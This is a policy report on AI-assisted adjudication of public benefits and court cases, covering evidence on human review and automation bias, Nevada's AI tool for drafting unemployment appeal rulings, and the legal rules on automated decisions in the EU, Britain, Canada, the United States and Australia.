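*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial, which involved 1,559 trial-court judges in Pakistan. Some of the judges received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani law, with either training in how to use it or only a general course on technology. A district with the median share of trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise. This makes a large increase in obvious mistakes less likely. But appeals are a poor way to count errors, as Robodebt showed, and it may take years to learn how many of these decisions the higher courts reverse.

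### Time to check

Staff lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on each default judgment, though they have to verify more than a dozen requirements and a typical file has about 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with a defect that should have blocked judgment. The court had granted all six. Debt buyers made those errors, not a machine, but a reviewer with four minutes would have the same difficulty with an AI draft. Lack of time probably explains much of the court's failure to catch the defects, though the students in the experiment also had a checklist, which is not standard at the court.

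*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how the catch rate depends on the number of facts a reviewer checks. An AI reviewer received drafts with financial figures for three companies, and some drafts contained one wrong number. When the reviewer could look up only one line in the companies' accounts, it caught a third of the errors. With nine lookups, it caught them all. These exact rates don't apply to people, because people get tired and AI reviewers don't, but a person with time to check only one fact in three will also miss most errors unless they can guess where the errors are.

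Extra time helps only if reviewers spend it on the right check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI that wrote software with a planted defect, such as ignoring customers' refunds instead of subtracting them. In 35 of 71 attempts they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and even then they did not always catch it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the display that people used to check an AI's work. The new version made them faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate, so a reviewer's confidence is a bad measure of a review tool.

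Both of those studies examined settings quite different from benefits decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research more broadly, saying that most of it either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely theoretical.

### Reading the file first

Suppose Denise's adjudicator opens her claim and sees "Recommendation: deny. Claimant stopped attending work." The adjudicator may then read the file looking for support, find the employer's letter on page 3 and stop. An adjudicator who began with the file might have reached the text message about Denise's mother. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel similarly warns fellow judges that AI can start to shape their analysis if they turn to it before reviewing the record.

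*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that seeing an AI's answers helps people less when the AI is wrong. On questions where an AI was unsure, researchers showed people its two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right, but by only five points when it was wrong, a gain that could have been chance. People who worked on parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same imbalance. The experiment used general tasks, not legal ones.

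An agency could require adjudicators to record a provisional decision before they see the software's recommendation. Cases where the two disagree would be useful data, and somebody should look at them again. But the adjudicator would do all the work of an unaided decision, so the agency would save little time. A sensible compromise might be to require this only for a random sample of claims and for every proposed denial.

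### The cost of disagreeing

Australia's aged care assessors had to give reasons when they used their remaining power to override the software, but not when they accepted its result. Rules like these give a busy reviewer who is unsure a strong incentive to agree. Fear of blame adds to that incentive. A practitioner quoted in *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) pointed out that the record would show what the tool had recommended, "but then you went and did something else".

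One remedy is to require adjudicators to give a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI. To accept a denial, Denise's adjudicator would have to cite the evidence that supports it and the strongest evidence against it, with page numbers. Agreeing would then take about as much effort as disagreeing, and the adjudicator would have to open the file. None of these experiments tested such a rule, and it could easily become a formality if adjudicators pasted in the AI's explanation. An agency should therefore try it on a random half of its staff and compare how many seeded errors each half catches.

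Managers should judge overrides by whether they were right. Punishing staff for frequent overrides encourages them to let mistakes through, but a minimum quota would encourage them to change correct results.

### Knowing where the software fails

The Los Angeles caseworkers might have done better if they had known which questions the chatbot tended to get wrong. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough. Gosciak and colleagues found little evidence in earlier research that such warnings work, and they worry that warnings could make people distrust correct answers.

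Specific information is more promising. If Denise's adjudicator knows that the software doesn't read attached photographs, they can open the screenshot of her text message first. The judges who outperformed the risk algorithm seem to have done something similar by making good use of facts it did not consider.

Training can also steer people towards uses that are easier to check. In Pakistan, judges who had learned to use JudgeGPT asked it more often to improve or summarise text, and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where false answers take more work to detect. They also logged in about 56 times each, compared with ten times for judges who had access but took only the general course.

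Schlegel suggests that judges start by asking the tool questions they can already answer, so that they learn where it is reliable. An agency that seeds errors can use them for this kind of training by showing each reviewer the ones they missed.

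## What changes when AI drafts the decision for a human to sign?

A reviewer who corrects every wrong result can still sign a decision that gives bad reasons. An official who gets only a recommendation has to write the explanation, and sometimes realizes while writing it that the recommendation was wrong. If software writes the explanation too, the official may never work through the reasons.

The best-documented example is in Nevada, where the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation has worked with Google since 2023 on a tool that drafts rulings in unemployment appeals. The Gizmodo news story *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (September 2024) called it the first of its kind in the country.

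### From the hearing to the signature

If Denise lived in Nevada, her appeal would go through these steps:

1. A referee hears Denise and her former employer over Zoom, and software produces a transcript.
2. The system searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals for relevant passages. The model receives these along with the transcript and the documents in her file. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model specific texts to work from, so that it depends less on what it learned in training.
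3. The model summarises the case and drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
4. The referee checks the draft and the law it cites, then signs or revises it. If the referee disagrees with the recommendation, DETR investigates the discrepancy.

The referee has an advantage over the caseworkers and law students in the experiments on human review. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, DETR's technology chief, Carl Stanfield, points out that referees took part in the hearing and know what to look for. A referee who remembers Denise reading her text message aloud will probably notice if the draft leaves it out, at least if the draft arrives before several other hearings blur the memory.

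Early mistakes can be hard to see at the end. If the transcription software turns "I couldn't do nights" into "I could do nights", the draft's reasoning may be sound but based on something Denise never said. The legal database also needs upkeep. Nevada's legislature updates its online law library only every two years, according to *You're mad at policy, not AI*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, so somebody has to add the changes in between.

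During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, says both problems are now fixed. An experienced referee can spot a wrong statute but cannot tell from the draft alone that the tool missed a document.

### Is the tool in use?

In June 2024, officials hoped to start using the tool that summer, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. In May 2025, Stanfield described the tool as if referees were already using it, and the state estimated that it had made the process four times faster. Nevada DETR then entered the tool for an award, and its entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reports that the tool had cut turnaround time by up to 75%.

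Yet in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that DETR had been testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. The tool had been less accurate than the state wanted. This account is the most believable because Sewell himself admitted that getting the tool's rulings right had taken much longer than the agency expected. A 2026 opinion column in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as already rolled out but gives no results. DETR does not appear to have published any since, so outsiders cannot tell how many real appeals the tool has handled or how often it was wrong.

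The award entry gives no error rate and does not explain how DETR measured the improvement. It also credits the tool with beating the Department of Justice's timeliness benchmarks, although the Labor Department sets the federal targets for these appeals.

Nevada cleared most of its appeals backlog before the tool launched, although some of the coverage suggests the tool was responsible. DETR had more than 40,000 outstanding appeals in 2023 and fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, when the launch was still months away.

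The whole project will cost US$2.6 million, of which DETR had spent about US$1.1 million by March 2026. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (Edelman, 2024) put the original contract at roughly US$1.38 million, though the two totals may not cover the same work. DETR is willing to abandon AI projects that disappoint, since it dropped one for processing invoices.

### What a 90% success rate means

The contract with Google requires a 90% success rate, where success means that state workers consider the drafted decision correct. Sewell wants the real rate to be a bit higher.

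If exactly 90% of drafts are correct, 1,000 appeals produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees catch half of them, 50 people or employers get a wrong decision. If referees catch only one in five, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did, about 80 do.

An average can also hide where the errors are. Suppose the tool gets 780 of the 800 easy appeals right, but only 120 of the 200 hard ones. The overall rate is still 90%, but a claimant with a hard case has a 40% chance of a wrong draft. Hard cases also take longest to write up, so a tired referee has the most reason to welcome a finished draft in those cases.

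The threshold measures agreement with state workers, who can be wrong. If a referee misread the law in an old appeal and the tool repeats the mistake, a tester comparing the two rulings may record a success. A tester who checks only the outcome may also pass a draft that reaches the right result for a bad reason.

None of this shows that the tool would make appeals less accurate, because nobody has published how often Nevada's referees are wrong when they work alone. Making 50 mistakes per 1,000 cases would be a large improvement if referees now make 120, but worse if they now make 30. Wisconsin's federal audit results are no substitute because they cover first decisions, not appeals. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems for Colorado and the Labor Department, told Gizmodo that a state should use such a tool only after establishing that it is "as good as or better than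 a human".

Older tests of AI on legal questions can't fill this gap. In 2024, Gizmodo cited a study in which commercial legal research tools that used retrieval gave wrong or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so a tool that DETR builds on a newer model could do much better. But DETR would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model.

### Where drafting saves time

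The main claim is that an AI draft takes five minutes, while a referee working alone takes three hours on average. The five minutes do not include the referee's check, which Stanfield estimated at three to five minutes in 2025, but by 2026 a DETR spokesperson was saying 10 to 30.

| Appeal | Writing time without AI | With AI, including the check | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very simple | 10–15 minutes | At least 15 minutes | None |
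| Average, by DETR's 2024 figure | 3 hours | 15–35 minutes | Nearly 2.5 hours or more |
| Many witnesses and documents | Up to a day | 35 minutes, if a short check is enough | Most of a day |

The referee can do something else while the software drafts, but even then the simplest cases save five minutes at most.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the time savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". That seems too strong for an average case, where a referee could spend an hour checking the draft and still save two. She is more likely to be right about the longest cases. A hearing can last five hours, which at 150 words a minute produces a 45,000-word transcript. Reading it at 250 words a minute takes three hours, so a referee who checks a draft in 30 minutes is working mostly from memory and notes.

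The savings also have to cover the tool's US$2.6 million cost. If an hour of a referee's time costs the state US$60 and the tool saves two and a half hours per appeal, that would take about 17,000 appeals. The stronger argument for the tool is that it could help in the next crisis. New claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000 when the pandemic began, and an agency can't train specialist referees that quickly. But Edelman warns that hurried approval could lengthen the queue if people then challenge the mistakes.

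### No consent and no opt-out

Claimants do not have to agree before the tool processes their appeal, and they cannot opt out. It is unclear whether DETR will tell them about the tool. State senator Dina Neal accuses the agency of contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge".

The lack of notice is the more serious problem. Claimants have never been able to choose how a referee prepares a ruling, and a right to refuse would mean little to Denise if refusing delayed her money. The ruling could easily include a sentence explaining that software wrote the first draft. That would give her a reason to compare the findings with what people said at the hearing, and to ask for the transcript before her time to appeal runs out.

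Neal also objects to giving Google access to state data. Under the contract, Google cannot see claimants' identifying information or use the confidential data for other purposes. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and considered the platform secure. He was more worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too much.

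### Reasons that nobody held

Suppose the referee thinks Denise should lose because she told her manager about her mother too late. The draft also denies her claim, but on the ground that she never asked to change shifts. The referee agrees with the result, finds the draft's reasoning persuasive and signs.

Denise then spends her appeal proving that she did ask for day shifts. She is answering a reason the referee never held, and she has no chance to answer the real one. The notice could mislead her even if it were clear, specific and correctly addressed. A test that counted only outcomes would count the draft as correct and approved by the referee.

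In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis explain why American law may not allow an official to simply approve a model's text. An agency must disclose the grounds on which it acted, and courts expect it to have examined the relevant information and reasoned from it to a decision. An official who only approves the text has done neither, and a court might call the stated reasons "contrived". They add that officials who rely on badly skewed staff summaries can breach their duty to consider what people have submitted, and that a skewed AI summary could lead to the same breach.

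Their argument is about making general rules, and they call it provisional. They criticize, among other things, a federal proposal that would have given a person 12 minutes to review an AI-written plan to repeal regulations. In Nevada, someone who heard the witnesses spends 10 to 30 minutes on a single appeal, which is far more defensible. But their point about reasons applies at least as strongly to an individual case, because Denise has to read the reasons to decide what to dispute.

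Some judges probably decide by instinct and find the arguments afterwards. But when they have to write those arguments down, they may discover that the arguments don't work and change the result. A language model can usually produce a fluent justification for either side, so a fluent draft is almost no evidence that the result is right.

### Facts from outside the hearing

In a hearing like Denise's, the referee must base findings of fact on evidence that the parties had a chance to answer. A drafting tool can break this rule without anyone intending it. The model may use general knowledge from its training, for example that warehouses usually offer unpaid leave. It may also carry over a detail from a past appeal in its database, or make one up.

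Law is different, because a referee may look up statutes and precedents that neither side mentioned. The past appeals in Nevada's database are useful here because they show how other referees applied a rule, but they also contain facts about other people. If a claimant in an earlier case turned down a leave of absence, the draft of Denise's ruling could include the sentence "The claimant declined an offer of leave", which would look normal there.

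Federal law lets agencies rely on some facts from outside the record, a practice called official notice, but a party who asks in time must get a chance to show that such a fact is wrong. State laws often have similar rules. Denise can't use that chance if neither she nor the referee realises that the fact came from outside the record.

The simplest protection is to require a source for each finding of fact, such as a time in the recording or a page in the file. The referee should check the cited passage and delete the finding if the passage does not support it. This works well against invented facts but does not reveal documents that the tool overlooked, so the draft should also list every exhibit and state how it bears on the decision.

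Mistakes could also spread between cases. DETR hopes that referees' decisions and feedback will keep improving the tool. But if DETR adds signed rulings to the database, an error that one referee misses could seem to support the same error in a later case. Labelling the AI-drafted rulings would at least let staff find them.

### Why a court may not fix it

Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. She warned that if a referee relies on an invented fact, the court may not be able to overturn the decision.

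Her warning is too broad, because courts generally require at least some evidence in the record for a finding. If nobody at the hearing mentioned leave, Denise should be able to get that finding set aside, provided she notices it. Her case is harder if there is evidence on both sides. The employer said she stopped turning up, and she said she had told Rob why. If the draft adopts the employer's account, a court may have to accept that choice.

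Courts defer to a referee's findings partly because the referee saw and heard the witnesses. That justification fails if a model wrote the finding from a transcript. The draft might describe Denise's evidence as "vague and inconsistent" when the recording shows she was upset and kept having to stop. A referee who found her believable should change the sentence, but one who had no firm view might leave it in. The court would then defer to an impression that no person formed. Tools like Nevada's should therefore leave the finding on credibility blank for the referee to write.

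### Keeping the drafts

Without the original draft, nobody can tell whether the referee or the software introduced a mistake. Matthew Dahl, a Yale researcher who studied legal AI tools, told Gizmodo that it is hard to capture a model's decision-making at one moment so that someone can examine it later. An agency can still record what went into the model and what came out. For each appeal it should keep:

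- the recording and the transcript
- the model version and the instructions it received
- the passages it retrieved
- the first draft
- the referee's changes, with the times of opening and signing

If the sentence about leave appears in the first draft and in a retrieved case but not in the transcript, an investigator can trace the error in minutes. The agency can then search for other rulings that used the same case. The times are also useful because a pattern of long rulings signed within a minute would be hard to explain.

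It is harder to decide whether Denise should see all this. American law usually protects drafts from disclosure so that officials can think candidly and change their minds. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court also held that a party should not have been allowed to question a cabinet secretary about how he reached a decision. These protections make sense for a referee's own notes, but the concern about candor does not apply to drafts written by software.

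Disclosing the draft might make referees reluctant to depart from its recommendation. If the software recommended paying Denise and the referee refused, she would quote the draft in her appeal. A sensible rule would require the agency to keep everything and give the claimant the first draft and its sources if she appeals. The referee's changes could stay private unless there were signs that nobody had really reviewed the draft. The appeals board could use the draft to find out where a finding came from, but not as a second opinion on who should win.

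### The Texas ban

The Texas State Office of Administrative Hearings prohibits using AI to analyze or decide its cases. Only its judges and legal counsel may evaluate evidence, assess witnesses' credibility and apply the law, so Nevada's tool would not be allowed there.

The ban still allows staff to use Microsoft Copilot and AI features in the legal database Westlaw for routine research and to make written decisions easier to read, but a person must review the results. A judge can clearly ask for shorter sentences, but it is less clear whether a judge can ask for a more convincing paragraph. If the software shortens "she may have received the letter" to "she received the letter", it has changed a finding of fact. Research can also affect the analysis, because a judge who sees only the cases the software selected may never consider the others.

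To protect privacy, SOAH also sets its AI tools not to log searches or store data. This makes the ban hard to check, because the office may have no record of what a judge asked the software to do. A secure internal log with the names removed would protect privacy nearly as well and let an auditor see whether judges follow the policy.

### Tools that prepare or check a case

Nevada's tool may have no published results, but agencies have tried less ambitious ones. Connecticut introduced a bot in 2021 to prepare food assistance renewals for staff. Ho and colleagues report that cases then took more days on average, although the bot saved time on the simplest ones. Workers had received too little training and did not trust the bot, so they repeated its work. In one state, some thought its requests for review came from a lazy colleague. Average days are an imperfect measure because they include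 time spent waiting for claimants, but the experience shows that workers' distrust of a tool can cancel the time it saves, much as blind trust can defeat a safeguard.

The British Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Its 2025 evaluation found that the tool saved about 23 minutes per case, but that figure excludes the 9% of summaries that were removed from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. In everyday use, someone would first have to find the faulty summaries. An asylum claim can depend on whether a person told the same story twice, so a summary that leaves out a hesitation or merges two dates could change the result.

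The US Social Security Administration has used software called Insight in the opposite way. People write the decision, and the software flags possible errors and inconsistencies in it. If Insight misses something, the agency is no worse off than it was without it, as long as staff don't become careless because they expect it to catch their mistakes. This saves much less writing time than Nevada hopes for, but the reasons for the decision come from a person.

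### Clerks and templates

Defenders of AI drafting can fairly point out that adjudicators have never written every word themselves. Social Security judges often instruct staff writers, who then draft the decision, and many agencies use templates. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse evidence, as long as the person who decides also considers it.

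This is a good answer to the claim that a referee must type the ruling. It is a weaker defence of Nevada's process, in which the AI's recommendation comes before the referee's decision. A staff writer at Social Security usually starts from the judge's decision and can ask what the judge thought of a witness. A template has fixed wording that anyone can inspect and leaves a blank where a fact is missing, whereas a model may fill that blank with plausible text.

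There is also a legal difference between a clerk's draft and a model's. Under Labor Department guidance from 2021, which Ho and colleagues discuss, only civil servants hired on merit may analyze facts to decide eligibility. Unlike a clerk, a model cannot meet that condition. Older guidance allows some automated decisions if the facts lead to only one conclusion, which is rarely true of a contested appeal.

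Stanfield recommends the tool partly as a training aid, because it can find law that a referee has never seen. This would help new referees, but they are also the least able to notice when the tool has chosen the wrong statute. Referees who learn the job by approving drafts may never get the practice that makes experienced referees good at checking them.

Nevada could keep much of the time saving by having referees decide before the software drafts the ruling. Requiring adjudicators to decide before they see a recommendation adds a lot of work when they would otherwise not have to study the file, but Nevada's referees have already heard the whole case, and the slow part is writing it up. At the end of Denise's hearing, the referee could note, "Allow. Told Rob about her mother, asked for day shifts, none available. Believed her." The software would then draft a ruling from those findings and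 add the relevant law, and the referee would check that it had not added any other reasons.

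## What does current law require?

In Nevada, a person signs every ruling that the software drafts. In some legal systems, a signature like that can exempt a ruling from the rules on automated decisions.

In a hypothetical case, Clara Novak, a former bus driver with multiple sclerosis, has received a disability benefit for six years. When the benefit comes up for renewal, software compares her form and medical records with past cases and recommends ending it. An official spends four minutes on the file, agrees and signs the letter ending the benefit. Clara could appeal in the European Union, Britain, Canada, the United States or Australia, because ordinary benefits law lets people challenge such a decision whether or not software was involved. The newer rules on automation affect what she learns about the software and how thoroughly an official had to check its recommendation.

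### European Union: what counts as "solely" automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives Clara a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the loss of a benefit. An agency can still automate the decision if a law authorises this and includes suitable safeguards. Because the software uses health data, the agency also needs either Clara's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

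If Article 22 applies, the agency has to tell Clara about the automation and, when she asks, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". If an automated decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, that person can also insist on human intervention and contest the result. When a law authorises the automation, that law has to set the safeguards, so Clara's safeguards depend on her country's law.

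Her agency will reply that an official made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar argument in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had decided. According to the German court that sent the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the company that knew the scoring method would escape Article 22, and the bank could not explain a method it did not know.

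If officials nearly always accept such recommendations, Clara can therefore argue that the recommendation was the real decision. Her case is close to the one before the court if a contractor scores her claim. The similarity is weaker if the agency runs the software itself, because the agency then has the method and the gap that worried the court does not arise.

The same court ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the material to the data protection authority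 or a court, which then decides what the customer may see.

For Clara, a good answer might be that the software recorded her as able to walk 200 metres and would have recommended keeping the benefit if the figure had been 50. Ruth Kowal's notice already included a similar line about the score she needed, but Clara has to ask for this information. The agency has a month to reply, or three in complex cases, and her deadline to appeal may pass before then.

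National data protection authorities enforce these rules, and Clara can also go to court and claim compensation. But a data protection authority cannot restore her benefit. She needs to use the ordinary benefits appeal in her own country for that.

### The AI Act starts later than planned

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or end them. Its main duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The duties in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

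From December 2027, Clara's agency will have to tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help decide her case. The agency must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to do so, and be able to disregard or override its output. The Act also requires the system's design to help them stay aware of automation bias.

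Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it would cover Clara's case even though an official signed the decision. But Clara may not be able to rely on it before December 2027, when the article that classifies systems as high-risk starts to apply. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that the amendment postponed, but the right still depends on the system being classified as high-risk.

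The AI Act as first passed gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so an agency that installs its software early may get extra time. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover such a system if no person was meaningfully involved in the decisions.

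### United Kingdom: more automation, with safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles do not apply to decisions made before that date. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now automate many important decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions.

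This changes less for Clara than for someone applying for a loan. Tighter rules still apply to decisions that use health data, and a benefits department needs explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. But British law has allowed computers to make many social security decisions since 1998, so the legal authority may already exist.

If the decision is solely automated, the department must give the person affected information about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* suggests that whoever intervenes should understand the model's limits and biases.

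The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, began consulting on draft guidance in March 2026. Under the draft, as Stevens & Bolton summarise it, the human decision-maker must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it, so rubber-stamping is not enough. Regulations in force since May also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code, which Burges Salmon expected later in 2026.

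Clara's official had the authority to disagree with the software's recommendation to end her benefit. It is harder to say whether four minutes were enough to understand the reasons for it, and whether Clara gets the safeguards depends on the answer. Either way, she can use the ordinary appeal process. She can ask for mandatory reconsideration within a month and then go to the First-tier Tribunal, which can restore the benefit. The ICO enforces the data protection rules but cannot restore the benefit.

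### Canada: the rules depend on the impact

Canadian federal departments have had to comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since April 2020. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them, so the signature on Clara's letter does not exempt her case.

Before using a system, the department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score and one of four levels:

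| Level | Expected impact | Who can decide | Explanation of a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none | Software alone | General information about common results |
| II | Moderate, probably short-term | Software alone | On request |
| III | High, difficult to reverse | A person must make the final decision | With the decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | A person must make the final decision | With the decision |

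A disability pension is some people's only income, so Level III seems right for Clara. She should learn in advance that software will help decide her case. The letter should then explain the software's role, the criteria it used, its output and the main reasons for the decision.

The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and the scoring can be lenient. A raw score above 50% leads to Level III, but the department can take 15% off if it earns at least 80% of the available points for measures that reduce the risk. A system that scores 58% would then fall to Level II, where software can end Clara's benefit on its own and she has to ask for the reasons. Good testing is a poor reason to remove the human decision-maker when the effect on the claimant is the same, though it may justify reducing some other duties.

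The directive is government policy, not an Act of Parliament. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, oversees compliance. Clara probably could not get the decision cancelled just because the department broke the directive, though a court can set aside a decision if the reasons given do not justify it. Her practical remedy is to request reconsideration within 90 days and then appeal to the Social Security Tribunal. The directive does not bind the provinces, which run much of Canada's disability assistance.

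### United States: a memo with exceptions

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memo M-25-21 on AI. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, with or without human oversight. AI used to make decisions on important federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact.

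Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum standards for these systems. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply. A 2024 memo also required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them. The 2025 memo dropped that requirement, so Clara might never learn that software recommended ending her benefit.

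An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum standards for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, which at least lets outsiders object. Limited pilot projects can also be exempt. The second ground is worrying in benefits work, because an agency with a large backlog can plausibly argue that human review impedes its operations, and staff have the least time to notice mistakes when there is a backlog.

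OMB and the agencies themselves enforce the memo. Clara cannot sue under it, so she has to rely on Social Security law. If the Social Security Administration decides that her disability has ended, it must explain the evidence and reasons in understandable language. She has 60 days to request reconsideration, and can then go to an administrative law judge and eventually a federal court. *Mathews* did not require a hearing before payments stop, but Congress later let people in her position keep their payments until the judge decides, if they ask within ten days of getting the notice. If she loses, she may have to repay the money.

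The memo applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover Nevada's unemployment tool. If a state used an algorithm to cut Clara's home care under Medicaid, as Arkansas did with Ethel Jacobs's, the algorithm would not have to meet the memo's standards, even though the federal government pays for much of Medicaid. Federal Medicaid rules would still require notice and a hearing.

### Australia: does a computer's letter count as a decision?

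In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter from the Australian tax office that appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest. An official had entered information into a template but had not decided to waive the interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. Nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter, so it was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions.

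The majority's view is risky for anyone who relies on an official letter. It could also make a harmful letter harder to challenge where a challenge requires a "decision", although the agency would then have no valid decision to enforce. Parliament can avoid the problem by treating the computer's output as an official's decision. Social security law has allowed computers to make decisions since 2001, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise automation. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells agencies seeking new laws to get express legal authority and name a person with ultimate responsibility. Clara then has somebody to appeal against, though that person may never have seen her file.

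### A privacy policy is a weak form of notice

From 10 December 2026, the privacy policies of federal agencies and many businesses must describe the personal information that computer programs use in decisions with significant effects on people. The policies must also list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and the kinds where a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper by Australia's privacy regulator, explains that "substantially" means the program is a key factor in helping a person decide. For example, a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline to help decide who gets a call first would count, but one that works out somebody's age would not.

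Clara's recommendation should count too. But she gets no personal notice, no right to ask how the software handled her case, and no new right to contest the result. She would have to read the privacy policy, see that the agency uses software for decisions like hers, and guess that it did so this time. Western Australia has gone further by requiring its public bodies, since July 2026, to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain them on request, and let people ask for human intervention.

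Agencies' record on voluntary disclosure is not encouraging. The same OAIC paper describes a review of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed that they did so, and for 74% the reviewers could not tell whether they did.

### Automated judgement in disability insurance

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 774,000 people, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Parliament passed that bill on 19 August 2026, and it became law the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. Under the original bill's timetable, the rules on automation took effect a week later.

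The law lets the head of the agency that runs the scheme, its CEO, arrange for computers to make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains how this is supposed to work:

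1. The provision must be on a list in the Act or in a later instrument made by the minister, which Parliament can reject. The Act lists three sections on payments and one on the contents of older support plans.
2. The CEO publishes a decision tree in a "standard operating procedure instrument". If certain facts are present, the answer is always yes or always no.
3. A computer must be able to establish those facts objectively.
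4. If a case does not fit the tree, it goes to a person.

For example, the computer can approve Clara's claim for a cheap shower chair if the chair is on an approved list and fits her plan. It can also reject a claim that would take her over her plan's funding limit. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, so people could not check them all.

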